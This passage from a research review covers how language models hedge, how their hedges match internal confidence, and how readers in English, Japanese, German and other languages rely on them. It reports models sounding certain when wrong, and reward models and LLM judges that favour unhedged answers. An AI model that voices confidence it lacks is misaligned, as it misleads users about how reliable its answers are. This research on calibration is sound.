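This imaginary model uses all seven phrases and never puts two in the wrong order, so it scores 1.0. But patients with a 65% chance of recovery would read that recovery is "virtually certain".

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the models' choices with published ranges for the phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while the other models they report were off by 24 to 41, and all nine tended to overstate the likelihood. So GPT-5.4 uses these phrases much as experts do. But in Budescu's 24-country survey, most ordinary readers' estimates fell outside the panel's ranges, even when they could consult the table. Readers will therefore misinterpret a model that follows the table closely, just as they misinterpret the panel.

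The low scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. A model that used only two of the seven phrases, always in the right order, would score just 0.36. The models did mostly stick to a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", which may have been sensible. For a forecast near 50%, the most scattered estimates in the test mostly ran from about 36% to 64%, and the tightest from 47% to 53%. "Completely uncertain" describes neither range well, but a model had to use it somewhere to get a perfect score. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57. That is still far below its likelihood score, so the gap seems real but smaller than it appears in the table.

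### Hedges on the model's own answers

A chatbot answering a question about heartburn has to base its hedge on its own confidence in the answer. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's internal confidence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model judge whether these contradicted the original.

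Liu and Cohan calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge and ignored what people mean by it. This was generous to the models, because a model might use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, which is odd but still informative to anyone who knows the pattern.

The confidence behind each phrase was fairly stable within one set of questions. A phrase's average confidence differed from the model's actual confidence by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, so a user who had learned how confident it was when it said "I think" on one subject would have to relearn this for another.

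The models also made little distinction between hedges. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the standard deviation between hedges was only 8% of their average. If that average were 80% confidence, most hedges would lie within about six points of it. The researchers point out that the models' internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, so there was uncertainty to express. But a few answers with very low confidence are enough to produce that range, and it would help to know how many there were.

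Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a separate category. Without that category, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, though it didn't fall for one small model. Whether a model hedges therefore seems more informative than which hedge it uses. A weak reader who notices that an answer is hedged may not lose much by confusing "possibly" with "probably", but one who misses the hedge altogether loses more.

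Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared phrases with accuracy instead. They collected human percentages for 115 phrases from earlier studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had models answer questions with such phrases and calculated which percentages would best predict whether the answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on science exam questions:

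| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| confident | 90% | 84% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The researchers fitted the values in the right-hand column using only 300 questions from each set, so a phrase that appeared in just a few answers, all of them wrong, could end up at 0%. The values don't show how GPT-4o would define the words. The researchers didn't ask it to, and it surely wouldn't define "likely" as "never happens". The values for more common phrases are probably more reliable, but the table doesn't show how often each phrase appeared.

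Duan and colleagues also report a result that depends less on individual phrases. They checked whether right answers tended to have more confident phrases than wrong ones, measuring confidence by the human percentages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The phrases did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, which scored 0.41, so a reader who trusted its more confident answers would have done slightly worse than one who ignored the phrases.

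### Asking models what the words mean

Other researchers have asked models for percentages, much as Wintle and colleagues asked people. Kejriwal's *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (2026) summarises one such comparison, published in *npj Complexity*, which covered 17 probability phrases and models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0. Models and people differed significantly on 13 of the 17 phrases, according to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' university. People put "likely" at about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. The models' estimates often shifted when the prompt was in Chinese, and they varied less when a sentence said "he" or "she" instead of "they".

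If GPT-4 writes "likely" for an 80% chance and the reader takes it as 65%, the reader trusts the answer too little. That may be harmless if it leads someone to check a trivia answer, but it matters if someone underestimates the risk in "This infection is likely to spread."

These models are now old, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than GPT-4, so newer models aren't necessarily better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and mostly gave similar but somewhat higher percentages. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. Most models also rated "unlikely" higher than people did, so a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" could be more reassured than the model's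 estimate justifies.

Some of that gap may come from the human figures, which Petridis and colleagues took from a summary of 20 much older studies. People's percentages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in that summary, while the models' add up to about 96. But the two averages for Wintle and colleagues' participants, who were surveyed far more recently, add up to 97, so the models look quite like recent readers on this pair of words.

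Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used phrases consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. On average, the second number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 27.7 for Llama3 8B. Answering "50" every time would have given an average difference of 25 points, smaller than Llama3 8B's.

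A model can pass this test and still hedge badly. It may rate "likely" at about 75% but use the word for an answer it would give 95% of the time. Liu and Cohan found this kind of problem in capable models.

### Training models to hedge

Training can make a model's hedges match its uncertainty more closely. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer each of thousands of trivia questions ten times, and measured how often the answers agreed. They matched each level of agreement to a phrase using a table based on studies of human readers, with "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for anything above 90%. Another model added the phrase to the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the results.

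On the faithfulness scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the phrases are unrelated to the model's internal confidence. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to 0.55 to 0.59, and training raised them to 0.71 to 0.79. Training also lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the one model for which accuracy was reported.

GPT-5 judged how confident each answer sounded. Its judgments agreed closely with the researchers' own labels on 100 answers, but the researchers based those labels on a published table rather than asking members of the public.

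When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This is faithful, since the model gave that name in only a minority of its attempts. But most people would wonder why it had mentioned him, and a reader who missed the "un-" would wrongly conclude that he probably directed it. "I don't know" would be shorter and much easier to understand.

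*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. The first learns to put a confidence number on each sentence. It gets a reward when the number is close to its internal confidence, and a larger one if it also correctly predicts how well its numbers match that confidence. The second model turns the numbers into hedges. On a revised version of the same scale, averaged over ten sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them.

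The trained Qwen3-8B hedged better than Gemini-3.1-Pro but was right less often, 57% of the time compared with 78%. Someone who never checks anything would be better off with Gemini. The small model's better hedges help only readers who notice them and act on them.

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the new hedges with those from the earlier training method. The judges preferred the new ones at least 95% of the time for being diverse, natural, helpful and suited to the context. Nobody tested whether readers understood the hedges. Varied wording could be a drawback for weak readers, who might do better with the same three or four phrases every time. The second model can adapt its hedges to a particular audience, so a plain version would be easy to produce and test.

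Both methods depend on knowing how confident a phrase sounds to a reader, and researchers sometimes use language models to estimate this. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which presents another method for rewriting answers, used a group of models to assign confidence values to hedges. If those models rate "possible" at 51% but readers take it as 37%, a rewritten answer that uses the word to express 51% confidence will convey only 37%.

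### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition does not require a fixed value for each phrase. It is very close to user-side calibration, but applies to a whole text rather than a single phrase.

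The definition also provides a training target. The model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to give each possible answer a probability, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. This rewards the model for conveying its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 70% of the time. Text that leads the reader to forecast 70% gets an average reward of −0.61. Text that leaves the reader at 50% gets −0.69, and text that leads the reader to forecast 95% gets −0.93, because the large penalty for each confident mistake lowers the average.

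Band and colleagues used two small models as the readers during training, since training with people would have been slow and expensive. These models had learned to imitate a larger model's forecasts. The researchers then tested the trained model, a version of Llama 2 7B, on trivia questions with both a simulated reader and human crowdworkers. Both kinds of reader made much better calibrated forecasts than with a version trained only to be accurate, and accuracy was as good or better. For science and biomedical questions, and for biographies, the researchers used only simulated readers.

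The agreement between people and models is encouraging, but the reading task was fairly easy. Many of the trained model's statements were percentages, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", which a reader could copy into a forecast. The researchers also told readers to ignore what they already knew, which people at home don't do. The main results don't separate readers by reading ability or by comfort with percentages.

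That separation matters because calibration depends on the reader. A paragraph full of percentages might be well calibrated for a crowdworker but useless to someone with weak number skills, like many of the clinic patients in Kandula and colleagues' study. Band and colleagues suggest that future models could learn confidence statements suited to particular groups of users. For people with limited literacy, researchers would first need to collect forecasts from them to learn what mistakes they make, such as missing the "un-" in "unlikely". The simulated reader would then have to make the same mistakes.

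## How English-speaking users respond to chatbot hedges

Even a hedge that matches the model's confidence is useful only if it changes what the reader does. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this with 404 crowdworkers in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people would know the answers to, and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a made-up "AI system A", with links to sources. The researchers adapted these from answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

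One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with either a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group didn't have the AI system.

People who saw only unhedged answers got 63.9% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8%, a significant improvement, and those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which wasn't significantly different from having no hedges. People without the AI system did best, at 74.2%, and nearly always searched the internet. That last result is weak evidence about today's chatbots, because the system was wrong half the time. The same data imply that if it had been right nine times in ten, people reading unhedged answers would have scored about 83% and people without the system about 77%.

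The hedges seem to have worked by making people look elsewhere. When an answer had a first-person hedge, the share of people who said they had searched the internet rose from 23% to 34%, and the share who said they had used the system's answer fell from 73% to 57%. This is a problem for weak readers because "I'm not sure" is easy to read, but medical web pages are usually much harder. Someone who can't manage those pages may be left doubting the answer and unable to check it, unless they have someone to ask.

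People also overstated how often they checked the linked sources. They reported reading them for 64% to 72% of questions but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links.

### A missing hedge is also a message

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared answers with a strengthener, which marks them as certain, answers with a weakener, which marks them as doubtful, and plain answers, which have no marker. In late 2023, the researchers gave 25 English speakers in the United States questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the beginning of an answer from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's…", and chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. The researchers did not collect information about the participants' education or reading ability.

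Participants relied on 89% of strengtheners, 86% of plain answers and 10% of weakeners, so saying nothing about confidence had almost the same effect as claiming to be certain. The results for individual phrases varied widely:

| Beginning of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm 100% certain it's | 96% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
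| I think it's | 44% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

Each of the 25 people accounts for four percentage points, so small differences aren't meaningful. But 17 relied on "likely" and only six on "probable", two words that the US intelligence scale treats as interchangeable. The clumsy wording may explain some of that gap.

The 10% reliance rate for weakeners is probably too low for real life, because participants who chose to look something up only had to click and never had to do the search. Kim and colleagues' participants had to do any checking themselves, and about half still went along with a hedged wrong answer.

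Research on how people interpret each other helps explain the trust in plain answers. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine experiments with 2,784 people. In one, 301 people rated everyday statements from 1 (needs checking) to 4 (doesn't need checking). "Jack owns two cars" scored 3.2 and "Jack surely owns two cars" scored 2.3. The plain version scored higher in all seven comparable pairs, and significantly higher in six. Of these participants, 92% were native English speakers and 69% had a degree.

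Listeners usually assume that people are telling the truth, and speakers don't normally say how certain they are of things nobody disputes. Hardly anyone says "I am certain it's raining" unless someone has suggested otherwise. Adding "certain" can therefore hint at a disagreement, or suggest that the speaker is making a judgment rather than reporting a fact. In another experiment, people tended to think that speakers who said they were certain of the time had guessed it, while speakers who just gave the time had looked at a clock.

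The effect isn't universal. When one climate scientist said "it is certain" that the sea would rise by 50 cm and another made a plain prediction, about two-thirds of participants trusted the first more. When the wording was "I am certain", only 42% did. These experiments involved human speakers, and people may judge a chatbot differently. But Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with these findings, and one of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that if the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

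A reader who overlooks "I'm not sure" sees what looks like a confident answer. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that someone who overlooked half of all hedges, and treated those answers as plain, would rely on about 48% of doubtful answers instead of 10%.

### Longer explanations and medium doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers, Padhraic Smyth and colleagues, tested user-side calibration directly. It asked people how likely they thought an answer was to be right, which neither of the earlier experiments did. According to UC Irvine (2025), their university, the researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each person saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

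With the model's ordinary answers, people consistently overestimated that chance. The researchers then had the model begin with "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on its internal confidence. People's estimates followed these phrases and moved closer to the model's confidence, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had added hedges at random, so their hedges couldn't have helped people tell the difference.

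Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate. This might matter especially for weak readers, who can see that an explanation is long even if they can't follow it. They might take the length as a sign of expertise, or they might give up and ignore the answer. We can't tell which from the experiment, but short explanations look safer in either case, and they also make a hedge easier to notice.

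Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a clue, with help from an AI system that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty about its suggestions. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the system was.

A guess about a word game is never as settled as the name of a capital city or the right dose of a medicine, so this result doesn't mean that chatbots should sound moderately unsure about everything. The researchers expressed medium uncertainty in plain text, which may mean that the text had no uncertainty marker. If so, the result fits the other evidence that people respond well to plain answers.

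### The cost of hedging correct answers

One objection to hedging is that it also makes people doubt correct answers. Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of this effect. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct when the system was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| System that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
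| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by about 15 when the system was wrong. By these figures, it improves decisions overall only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. The first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points and raised it by 8, so its threshold is about 26%. These thresholds are very approximate because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show why a chatbot that hedges nearly every answer could make decisions worse overall if most of its answers are correct.

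The thresholds also give all mistakes equal weight. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold for the impersonal hedge falls from 43% to about 7%. The penalties in Juanchich and colleagues' landslide game had the same ratio, and the more cautious wording led to better outcomes there too.

A hedge can be dangerous if it makes a reader doubt correct advice to "get medical help straight away". A chatbot can hedge its explanation of someone's heartburn with little risk, but it should keep that hedge well away from the warning about bleeding.

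It is uncertain whether readers keep hedged and unhedged answers apart. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group scored 43.6%, compared with 33.0% for people whose system never hedged. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made them more careful with the rest. This didn't seem to make them reject right answers, since they scored 92.2% on unhedged right answers, compared with 88.5% for the group that saw no hedges. But they could check the answers, and readers who can't might become suspicious of everything.

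First-person hedges may also make people less willing to use a chatbot again. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system again averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.25 without hedges. One participant called the system "very non-committal". With impersonal hedges, the average was 3.36. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to choose impersonal hedges or none at all, even though first-person hedges helped people most.

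Training can give a model a similar bias against hedges. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during training according to what human raters seem to prefer. Its average score was 4.0 for plain answers, 0.8 for answers with strengtheners and −1.9 for answers with weakeners. In the data used to train the reward model, raters had rejected answers with weakeners slightly more often than they had chosen them.

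Over a longer period, false certainty seems to do more damage than needless doubt. Zhou and colleagues had three more groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with Marvin and see after each round whether they had decided well. For the first group, the markers always matched the truth, and people learned to use them almost perfectly. During the first 20 rounds, Marvin was wrongly certain five times for the second group and needlessly doubtful five times for the third. The markers were accurate for both groups in the last 30 rounds, when the third group recovered and made good decisions 98% of the time. The second group didn't fully recover and made good decisions 86% of the time.

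### Marking, ranking or removing doubtful passages

When a long answer opens with a hedge, the reader can't tell from it which part to doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that earlier experiments treated uncertainty as a single score or a simple phrase. Some newer designs mark particular passages as uncertain instead.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared several ways of doing this. They gave 148 IBM employees in 22 countries short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Each person judged whether statements about the subject were correct, and could open the Wikipedia page to check.

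| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Trust in the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| False parts replaced with "[..]" | 86% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Participants made significantly better judgments when the false parts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted, but not significantly better than when the text was left unchanged. The result for orange highlighting is surprising because the highlights were accurate, so anyone who rejected the orange statements and accepted the rest should have got nearly everything right. Most participants had studied or worked with AI, yet many didn't use the colour that way. Readers with less experience would probably need the colour explained. In Wolf and colleagues' study, patients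 gave their own meanings to the colours of medicine stickers.

The vague version is the easiest of these for a weak reader because there is no symbol to interpret and nothing extra to look up. In Do and Geyer's example, "moving to Paris in 1950" becomes "moving to another country in the 1950s". That works for a biography, but a patient who asks how many tablets to take can't use "a small number". "I don't know, ask a pharmacist" would be a better answer.

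The comparison also makes the designs that hide information look better than they would in practice, because human annotators had identified the false facts and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. Software would miss some errors and remove some true statements. The errors it missed would appear as plain answers, which people tend to believe.

U-Lens, a system from Tsinghua University in Beijing, keeps the whole text and helps users decide what to check. It highlights doubtful words and passages, ranks them in a list, and opens a card for each one that explains the problem and suggests what to do, such as searching the web. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 18 people aged 18 to 26, with education from bachelor's to PhD level. Participants had to prepare a long AI-generated text for a teammate and could check only five things in it. Each person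 did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

People finished in an average of 22 minutes with U-Lens, compared with 29 with the simpler display. They wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75. They also found the work less mentally demanding. They judged what was true more accurately (72.5% compared with 62.5%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a study this small could easily miss a real improvement.

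A ranked list could help slow readers a great deal, because it shows them where to start. But U-Lens also gives them more to read. Eight of the 18 participants said the explanations contained too much or were repetitive, and one skipped parts of them. This would be a bigger problem for slow readers. The system has a concise setting that shows only the main concern and the recommended action, which would be the obvious version to try with them. They would still need to be able to carry out the action, and an action such as a web search involves a lot of reading.

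Highlighting also changes how people treat the rest of the text. Six participants worried that their reading had become fragmented or that they might overlook errors elsewhere. Commenting on an error in an unmarked sentence, one said, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". An unmarked sentence in U-Lens seems to work like a plain answer in Zhou and colleagues' game, and it's more persuasive when the sentences around it are marked.

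### The readers these experiments left out

None of these experiments reports separate results for people with limited literacy, and their screening for careless participants may also have removed weak readers. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of their 656 responses, partly through checks on speed and attention. They also required workers to have completed at least 2,000 tasks with a 99% approval rating, after pilot studies with looser rules produced unusable data. Do and Geyer dropped anyone who rated their own English as very basic, and Steyvers and colleagues recruited only native speakers.

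Zhou and colleagues' filter is the most troubling for this question. To remove people who weren't trying, they excluded the 20% with the lowest scores in the game. A good score depended on telling "I'm certain" from "I'm not certain", so a conscientious player who kept missing the "not" would have looked like someone clicking at random. The near-perfect use of accurate markers therefore comes from people who could already read them, and weak readers may learn more slowly or not at all.

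## Chatbot hedges in French, German and Japanese

Almost all the experiments on how people respond to chatbot hedges used English, but how often people hedge varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) summarise earlier linguistic research in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. English and French speakers mostly use moderate phrases such as "I believe", Japanese speakers lean towards weaker ones such as "maybe", and German and Mandarin speakers express certainty more often. Rathi and colleagues tested whether chatbots copy these habits and whether readers allow for them.

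### How often the models were wrong when they sounded certain

The researchers tested the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024. They collected GPT-4o's answers in September 2024, except for the Mandarin ones, which they collected in February 2025, so the results describe models that are now old. Each model answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The non-English questions were machine-translated from English, and only the Japanese ones had been checked by hand.

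Chatbots rarely mention their confidence unless someone asks, so each prompt contained ten sample answers, five that sounded certain and five doubtful. Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. Answers rated 6 or 7 counted as strengtheners, those rated 1 or 2 as weakeners, and the rest as moderate. For Llama's answers, the researchers used software trained on these ratings.

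| Share of answers that were wrong | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, strengtheners | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all answers | 33% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strengtheners | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strengtheners | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

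In all four languages, GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used strengtheners than it was overall, so its certainty was somewhat useful as a sign that an answer was right. Llama's certainty was almost useless for this. The smaller Llama's German result looks odd, because the model officially supports German but did slightly worse than random guessing, which would be wrong 75% of the time on these four-option questions. The model may have had trouble with the test format or the translated questions.

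### What bilingual readers did

For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people online for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person played the game from Zhou and colleagues' study 30 times in English and 30 times in the other language, choosing each time whether to rely on an AI answer or look it up.

The same people played in both languages, so differences between participants can't explain a difference between the languages. Participants treated French phrases much like English ones. They relied less on German strengtheners than on English ones. In Japanese, they relied more than in English on every kind of marked answer, including the doubtful ones.

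The percentages for each language are harder to compare because the English figure averages all three groups. People relied on 55% of French strengtheners and 66% of English ones. But the French speakers responded similarly to both languages, so they were probably just warier than the other two groups.

### Working through the risk formula

Rathi and colleagues combined the two halves of the study in one formula:

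overreliance risk = share of strengtheners people relied on × share of strengtheners that were wrong

| GPT-4o | Relied on | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

By this measure, the risk is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. Most of the difference comes from the model rather than the readers. People relied on Japanese strengtheners 1.19 times as often as on English ones, but the Japanese ones were wrong 1.32 times as often. If people had relied on both equally often, at the English rate, the risk in Japanese would still have been 9.9%.

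The error rates come from the school and professional questions, while the reliance rates come from 60 geography questions chosen because few people would know the answers. Multiplying the two also assumes that people trust wrong answers as readily as right ones. That had to be true in the game, because participants never saw the answers. Someone who knows a little about a subject would spot some of the mistakes, so the real risk is probably lower.

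The formula also covers only answers that sound certain. Strengtheners made up 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers in English and 53% in German. Multiplying the formula's result by these shares gives the chance that a marked answer sounds certain, is wrong and gets relied on, which is about 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. In Japanese, 59% of the marked answers were weakeners, so at most 41% were strengtheners, and the chance is at most 4.8%. Japanese drops below German, and would drop below English too if strengtheners made up less than about 27% of the marked Japanese answers.

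The risk is larger than this because people also rely on answers that sound less certain. More than half of the marked English answers were moderate, and some of those were wrong too. GPT-4o also failed to produce a usable marker in 71% of its English answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers left these out. People relied on answers without markers even more than on answers with strengtheners, so leaving them out probably makes English look safer than it is. The study found overreliance in all four languages, but it doesn't establish which is the most dangerous.

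### Why Japanese readers might discount a hedge

Rathi and colleagues explain the Japanese result by saying that hedges are so common that readers discount them. *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse* (Lauwereyns, 2000) counts *omou* ("I think"), *tabun* ("probably") and *kana* ("I wonder") among the language's hedges. If people add *omou* even to things they know, listeners can no longer use it to tell which statements to doubt.

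Discounting GPT-4o's hedges was also fairly sensible. The model got 77% of the Japanese questions right and was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, so most of its hedged answers were correct. The danger is that the few hedges that signal serious doubt look just like the others.

The German result fits the same idea, since strengtheners are common in German and people relied less on answers that used them. The Japanese result for strengtheners fits less well, because discounting hedges doesn't explain why people also relied more on answers that sounded certain. People may give strong claims more weight in a language where such claims are rare, but nobody tested that.

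The choice of phrases could also explain some of the difference. GPT-4o's most frequent Japanese weakeners were mostly versions of *to omou* ("I think that"), while its most frequent English ones included "It could be" and "It might be". In Zhou and colleagues' English game, people relied on "I think it's" far more often than on "Maybe it's". If the bilingual participants mostly saw these common phrases, they were comparing a mild hedge in Japanese with stronger ones in English.

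All the participants rated themselves as advanced in both languages, so the experiment shows an effect of language on fluent readers, not an effect of literacy. It does suggest testing whether weaker readers miss *to omou*. The hedge comes at the end of the sentence, after the answer, so a person who stops reading at the answer won't reach it.

The reliance test left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weakeners in it, although GPT-4o sounded most certain in Mandarin. Strengtheners made up 80% of its marked Mandarin answers, and 18% of them were wrong, the highest rate of the five languages. If Mandarin readers relied on them as often as people relied on the English ones, about 9.6% of marked answers would sound certain, be wrong and be relied on, nearly twice the German figure.

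### Malay, Indian and African languages

Later research has covered more languages but has mostly tested models rather than readers. In colloquial Malay, one short word can show how sure a speaker is. A speaker who says *Dia dah makan, kan?* ("He already ate, right?") expects agreement, while *ke* can mark a real question, as in *Awak marah ke?* ("Are you mad?").

*Can Large Language Models Handle Discourse Particles?* (Yusoff, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 187 Malay sentences based on social media posts. The models correctly judged whether the speaker sounded certain, uncertain or neither about 67% of the time. When they had to fill a gap with *kan*, *ke* or nothing, they were right 43% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A model that confuses the two words could sound sure where it should be asking. Some of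 the difficulty comes from the written form, since Malay speakers also use intonation to show what they mean.

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' percentages scored 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages for separating right answers from wrong ones. In the African languages, hedges based on those percentages would hardly help a reader decide which answers to check, however they were worded.

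The models' internal probabilities did somewhat better, at 0.60 in the African languages. A developer could use them to decide when a model should answer and when it should say "I don't know". But to be wrong no more often than in English, the model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Even if its confidence had separated right from wrong answers perfectly, it could have answered only 51%, because it got so many wrong.

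Grimbly could not establish whether the models were worse at judging their own answers in these languages or whether the questions were harder for them. The effect on someone asking in one of these languages is the same either way. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the biggest commercial chatbots may do better.

Automatic scoring could also train models to hedge less. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They gave it pairs of equally correct answers, one hedged and one not, and asked which was more correct. It could call a tie, but it chose the unhedged answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. In another 1,280 pairs, where the hedged answer was right and the unhedged one was wrong, it chose the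 wrong answer only twice.

This resembles how the English reward model scored plain answers highest. The questions were short and factual, and the judge had the correct answer, so a hedge added nothing. The result still suggests that training on such judgments could remove hedges from correct answers in several languages.

### Hedges in machine translation

A developer could also write the hedges in English and have a model translate them. Human translators have weakened likelihood words or reversed their meaning, and models make similar mistakes.

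Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave most probability phrases similar percentages in English and Chinese. But the percentages for "we doubt" differed between the two languages by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. One possible reason is that the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". A reader could therefore take "we doubt it's cancer" to mean the opposite, "we suspect it's cancer".

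In *CONFI-Lingual*, Chechelnitsky, Lakshmy and colleagues had GPT-4o translate English confidence phrases into 17 languages and back, 3,570 times in all. Software trained on Zhou and colleagues' reliance data scored the phrases before and after. About 75% kept roughly the same strength, 15% came back more confident and 10% less confident. Seven languages, including Japanese and Mandarin, showed no significant tendency towards more confidence. In one case, "I'm pretty certain it's" came back from Kannada, a language of southern India, as "it may be surprising that".

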